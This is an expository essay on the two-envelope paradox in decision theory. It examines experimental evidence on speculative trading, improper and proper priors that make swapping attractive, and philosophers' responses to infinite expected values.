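Students bought more often when more steps of reasoning separated them from the highest price, and when they were less likely to be last. Moinas and Pouget call this a "snowball effect". It fits a model in which people usually choose the better option but sometimes make mistakes, and make costly mistakes less often. It also fits a model in which people group several prices together and expect others to behave the same way at all of them. If Ali reasoned like that, he might use how often Baba agrees overall to predict how Baba would answer with $20. In further experiments, executive MBA students also speculated, as did people who had played the game repeatedly.

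The bubble game encourages people to take part more than Nalebuff's game does. Its traders can gain as a group at the financiers' expense, since three traders who all buy turn 3 euros into 20, while Ali and Baba only move money between themselves. A buyer in the bubble game risks one euro to win nine, so a risk-neutral trader should buy if the chance of reselling is above 10 percent. Since 3 of 29 students bought when they were sure to be last, a trader just before them could about break even by relying on that mistake. Ali, with $10, stands to win $10 or lose $5, so she needs much better odds that Baba will agree to trade when he has $20. The Toulouse figures therefore probably overstate how often people would offer to trade envelopes.

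People also take such bets for reasons other than outside money. Erev, Gilat-Yihyie and colleagues (2015) report in *On loss aversion, level-1 reasoning, and betting* that people often bet in games where the players as a group lose money, even where a dislike of losses and a limited depth of reasoning would both lead them not to bet.

So if Ali has $10 and doubts that Baba has followed the steps, she may do well to ask to trade after all. With $80 she should still refuse. She could gain only if Baba had $160 and agreed to trade, and he doesn't need to think about her strategy to see that trading would lose him money. Only about one in ten of the Toulouse students made the corresponding mistake.

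## Whether unlimited amounts bring the paradox back

The chain of refusals starts from a largest possible amount. If Ali's envelope has no upper limit, Baba may never be certain that he holds the larger sum, and the chain cannot start. Nalebuff therefore asks whether some prior could make Baba want to swap whatever amount he finds. Under such a prior, both players would ask to swap in every game, and neither would have miscalculated the odds.

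### Even odds at every amount

Baba's argument for a 25 percent gain works only if, whatever amount he finds, the other envelope is equally likely to hold double or half. If the possible amounts are discrete, this requires infinitely many equally likely amounts. Their weights add up to infinity, so they form an improper prior rather than a probability distribution.

Nalebuff applies the same reasoning to amounts that can take any positive value. He concludes that Baba would need a uniform density, with the same height from zero to infinity. (The chance that Ali's amount falls in a short interval is roughly the height of the density there times the length of the interval.)

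He is right that no proper prior gives even odds everywhere, but a uniform density would not give them either. Suppose Baba finds between $20 and $21. After heads, Ali has between $10 and $10.50. After tails, she has between $40 and $42, an interval four times as wide. Under a uniform density, tails is therefore four times as likely as heads, and the probability that Ali has double is 4/5. In general, if f is the density of Ali's amount,

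P(Ali has 2X | Baba has X) = 4f(2X) / [f(X/2) + 4f(2X)].

The odds are even at every amount if f(X/2) = 4f(2X), which is true of a density proportional to 1/x. That prior is improper too, because it gives equal weight to every doubling, such as $1 to $2 or $2 to $4, and the doublings continue without end toward both larger and smaller amounts.

The factor of 4 follows from the rules of the coin-flip game. The closest published correction appears to be for the standard version. In *The Two-Envelope Paradox: A Complete Analysis?* (1994), David Chalmers points out the same slip in a proof by Castell and Batens. The factor in the standard version is 2, because the prior concerns the smaller of the two amounts, which is either X or X/2. A uniform density then gives a probability of 2/3 that the other envelope holds double, and a 1/x density again gives even odds.

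Gill defends the 1/x prior by arguing that a player who knows nothing about an amount also knows nothing about twice or three times that amount, so multiplying every amount by the same number should leave the prior unchanged. Only weights proportional to 1/x have that property. A proper prior can come close by following 1/x between a very small and a very large limit. Baba's odds are then even at nearly every amount he is likely to find.

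### Dolbear's proof

Baba needs only a better than one-in-three chance that Ali has double. F. Trenery Dolbear Jr. of Brandeis University, another of Nalebuff's readers, argued that no density could guarantee that chance. Using the formula without the factor of 4, he reasoned that f(2X) must be at least half of f(X/2). The density can then at most halve each time the amount quadruples, so it falls no faster than 1/√x. The area under such a curve is infinite, so the density cannot be proper.

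With the factor of 4, f(2X) need only be an eighth of f(X/2). The density can fall almost as fast as x^−1.5 and still leave Baba eager to swap, and that is fast enough for the area to be finite. Take, for example,

f(x) = αx^−(1+α) for x ≥ 1, where α is between 0 and 1/2.

This is a proper density. If Baba finds less than $2, Ali must have double. If he finds more, the probability that Ali has double is 1/(1 + 4^α), which is above one third. With α = 1/4 it is about 0.41, and Baba expects to gain 12 percent by swapping.

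Dolbear assumed that any positive amount was possible, whereas this density has a minimum of $1. But the density α(1 + x)^−(1+α) covers all positive amounts and still makes Baba willing to swap at every one of them. Nalebuff accepted Dolbear's proof and looked for exceptions only among discrete amounts. He found some, but they also exist for continuous amounts.

### A game in which both players always want to swap

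Suppose Ali has $1, $2, $4, $8 and so on without limit, and the probability that she has $2^n is 0.2 × 0.8^n. These probabilities add up to 1, so the prior is proper. Ali still expects to gain 25 percent by switching, whatever amount she has.

If Baba finds $0.50 or $1, Ali must have double. At any larger amount, the probability that she has double is

0.8² / (1 + 0.8²) = 0.39,

and her envelope is worth 2 × 0.39 + 0.5 × 0.61 = 1.085 times his. He therefore expects to gain at least 8.5 percent whatever he finds. If he has $4, for instance, he expects to gain 34 cents.

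Neither player ever has a reason to refuse, so neither learns anything from the other's willingness to trade. Each is right to trade if the other is always willing, so Ali asks and Baba agrees in every game, even under Nalebuff's rules.

Baba can expect to gain from swapping at every amount only if the expected values are infinite. Let Ali's envelope hold a on average and Baba's hold b. The coin flip makes b = 5a/4, but if Baba expects to gain at every amount, then averaging over the amounts gives a > b. No finite positive a and b can satisfy both conditions. In this game, a is 0.2 × (1 + 1.6 + 1.6² + …), which grows without limit. The no-trade theorem does not apply because it requires finite expected values.

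Baba may not always want to swap even when the expected values are infinite. If the probability of each amount is r times that of the next smaller amount, the expected values are infinite when r is at least 0.5, but Baba wants to swap at every amount only if r is above 1/√2, or about 0.71. With r = 0.6, he would lose about 10 percent on average by swapping at $2 or more.

Nalebuff's example uses r = 1/√2. He writes that the odds are always two to one that Baba has the larger amount, which would make Baba indifferent to switching, and that the same reasoning makes Ali indifferent. Those odds are correct for Baba, except at the smallest amounts, if the prior describes Ali's envelope in the coin-flip version. But by this point Nalebuff has returned to the standard version, and he labels the prior as the probability of the smaller amount.

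With that label, a player who finds $8 must compare the probability that the smaller amount is $8 with the probability that it is $4. These amounts are one step apart in the series, not two, so the odds are only √2 to one that he has the larger amount, and he expects to gain 12 percent by swapping. The example therefore never makes both players indifferent. In the coin-flip version Ali still expects a 25 percent gain, and in the standard version both players want to swap. Nalebuff's broader point still holds, because if the probabilities decline slightly more slowly than in his example, Baba wants to swap in either version.

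### Whether infinite expected value is to blame

Nalebuff thinks such examples are nonsensical because the infinite expected value would mean that Ali and Baba should pay any price for an arbitrarily small chance of finding out what is in their envelopes. He also proves that the problem does not depend on risk neutrality. If both players always want to trade, their expected utility must be infinite, where utility measures how much an amount is worth to the player.

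Chalmers at first took a similar view. He argued in 1994 that each envelope can be worth 1.12 times the other if both are worth an infinite amount, so there is no contradiction. He later decided that this explained the arithmetic but not what a player should do, and returned to the problem in *The St. Petersburg Two-Envelope Paradox* (2002). In that paper's version, someone fills each envelope separately by tossing a coin until it lands heads, then putting in $2^n, where n is the number of tosses. Each envelope has an infinite expected value, but any amount a player finds is finite. The player would therefore prefer the other envelope whatever amount they found, even though the two envelopes are exactly alike before the player looks.

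Chalmers concludes that an option can be better given each possible amount and still not be better overall. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tacitly Infinite Decision Problems* (2025) draws the same conclusion about the standard version of the paradox.

For example, in the game with the 0.8 prior, Baba is $14.58 ahead if we count only the deals in which Ali has at most $1,024, weighting each by its probability, but Ali is $5.21 ahead if we count only those in which Baba has at most $1,024. Both leads grow without limit as the cut-off rises. If there were a largest amount, both counts would include every deal once the cut-off reached it, so they would agree. With unlimited amounts, the two counts never cover the same deals, so there is no overall average.

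Clark and Shackel (2000), in *The Two-Envelope Paradox*, argue that pointing to infinite expected values is not enough to resolve the paradox. They construct a prior for the standard version under which a player expects to gain by swapping, whatever amount they find, and the average of those expected gains is 7/12 of a pound. This average, which seems to favour swapping, is finite even though the envelopes still have infinite expected values.

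Clark and Shackel then describe a second game with the same prior. Someone fills the first envelope, then puts half or double that amount in the second, with odds that depend on the first amount. They think a player holding the first envelope should always swap in this game, whereas a player holding one of a shuffled pair should be indifferent. The expected values are infinite in both games, so infinity alone cannot explain the difference. They think the right calculation depends on how the envelopes were filled. With a shuffled pair, each deal should be counted together with the deal that swaps the two amounts, which makes the average gain zero.

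Christopher Meacham and Jonathan Weisberg replied in 2003 that an average of expected gains is not the expected gain from swapping. The expected gain is undefined because the sum depends on the order in which the terms are added, so standard decision theory does not rank the two options. They also objected that the argument from symmetry assumes the indifference it is meant to establish. Clark and Shackel, in *Decision Theory, Symmetry and Causal Structure*, answer that leaving the options unranked abandons the problem, since decision theory would then not rank the options in their second game either, where they think the answer is clear.

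But that answer is doubtful, because each pair of amounts, such as £4 in your envelope and £8 in the other, has the same probability in both games. A player who cares only about money therefore has no reason to treat the two games differently.

In *The Two-Envelope Paradox: An Axiomatic Approach*, Franz Dietrich and Christian List (2005) turn this thought into a principle that a player should be indifferent between two gambles if they give every amount the same probability. This settles the standard version for a player who hasn't looked, without using infinite sums. They still accept that a player who has looked should swap if the other envelope has a higher expected value. These two pieces of advice conflict only under the rule that an option is better overall if it is better given every possible observation. Dietrich and List reject that rule but keep a weaker one, that an option is better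 if it pays more in every possible deal.

Ackermans reaches a similar conclusion after sorting the infinite arguments for swapping into five kinds. One contains a formal error, and the other four depend on questionable decision rules. According to one such rule, you should avoid an option if you are certain you will later wish you had chosen the other. Under these priors, a player who keeps an envelope and then looks inside is certain to wish they had swapped. Ackermans takes this as a reason to doubt the rule rather than to swap.

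### Whether Baba's envelope is still better

Dietrich and List's principle does not settle the coin-flip version, because the amounts in the two envelopes have different probability distributions. With the 0.8 prior, Baba has at least $2 with probability 0.82, compared with 0.80 for Ali. But he may have only 50 cents, which Ali never does.

Lee rejects the common view when the expected values are infinite, and argues that all the proposed arguments for it fail. The most obvious argument is that Baba's envelope is worth 5/4 as much on average. This argument does fail, because 5/4 of infinity is still infinity.

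Baba's envelope is better on average whatever Ali has, but with the 0.8 prior, Ali's is also better on average whatever Baba has. An argument for Baba's envelope on this basis would therefore support Ali's as well.

An example in Goodsell (2023), *Unbounded Utility*, is a problem for anyone who defends the common view by saying that Ali's amount deserves priority because it was fixed before the coin flip. Two gambles depend on the same series of coin tosses. The first pays 2^n if the first tails comes on toss n. The second follows the same rule but ignores the first toss and starts counting from the second. If the second gamble pays 2^n, the first pays either 2 or 2^(n+1), depending only on the opening toss, for an average of 2^n + 1. The first gamble is therefore better by 1 on average whatever the second pays, just as Baba's envelope is better by a quarter whatever Ali has. Yet any given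 amount is equally likely under either gamble, so it is hard to see how either could be better.

Lee is therefore right to reject these arguments, but that doesn't show that the common view is always false. Suppose a player values money only up to some cap, so that with a cap of $1,000, any larger amount is worth the same as $1,000. The expected values are then finite. With the 0.8 prior, Baba's unopened envelope is better for every cap of $4 or more, and its advantage grows without limit as the cap rises. This comparison uses only the probabilities of the amounts in each envelope, so it doesn't depend on how the deals are grouped. It is a good reason to prefer Baba's envelope, although someone could deny that what holds for every cap must hold without one.

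For some priors, raising the cap never settles which envelope is better. Suppose Ali has $1, $100, $10,000 and so on, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Ali's envelope is better with a cap of $100, Baba's with a cap of $200, Ali's with a cap of $10,000, and Baba's with a cap of $20,000. The answer keeps changing, which fits Lee's view much better.

All this applies to unopened envelopes. Once Ali finds $8, she is choosing between $8 and an even chance of $4 or $16, and both options have finite expected values. If she is risk-neutral and can force a swap, she should. With the 0.8 prior, the same is true of Baba once he has looked in his envelope.

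One way to avoid these cases is to hold that there is a limit to how valuable outcomes can be. Goodsell, who traces this form of the paradox to Nalebuff's column, notes that many plausible ethical theories imply there is no such limit. For example, someone might think that a one-in-n chance of creating n people with wonderful lives is as good as creating one such person for certain, however large n is. Goodsell therefore accepts unlimited value and gives up the step from "better given every amount" to "better overall". He proves that the resulting decision theory is consistent.

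Gill thinks theories of unlimited utility are the wrong response, because much the same trouble arises when everything is finite. Suppose the 0.8 prior stops at $2^40, about $1.1 trillion. Baba should then keep his envelope only if he finds one of the two largest possible amounts, which happens about once in 33,000 games. Always swapping would cost him a fifth of his money on average, yet he could play thousands of times without seeing the losses that produce that average. The limit also brings back the chain of refusals, but Ali would need about forty steps of reasoning before she refused to trade $1.
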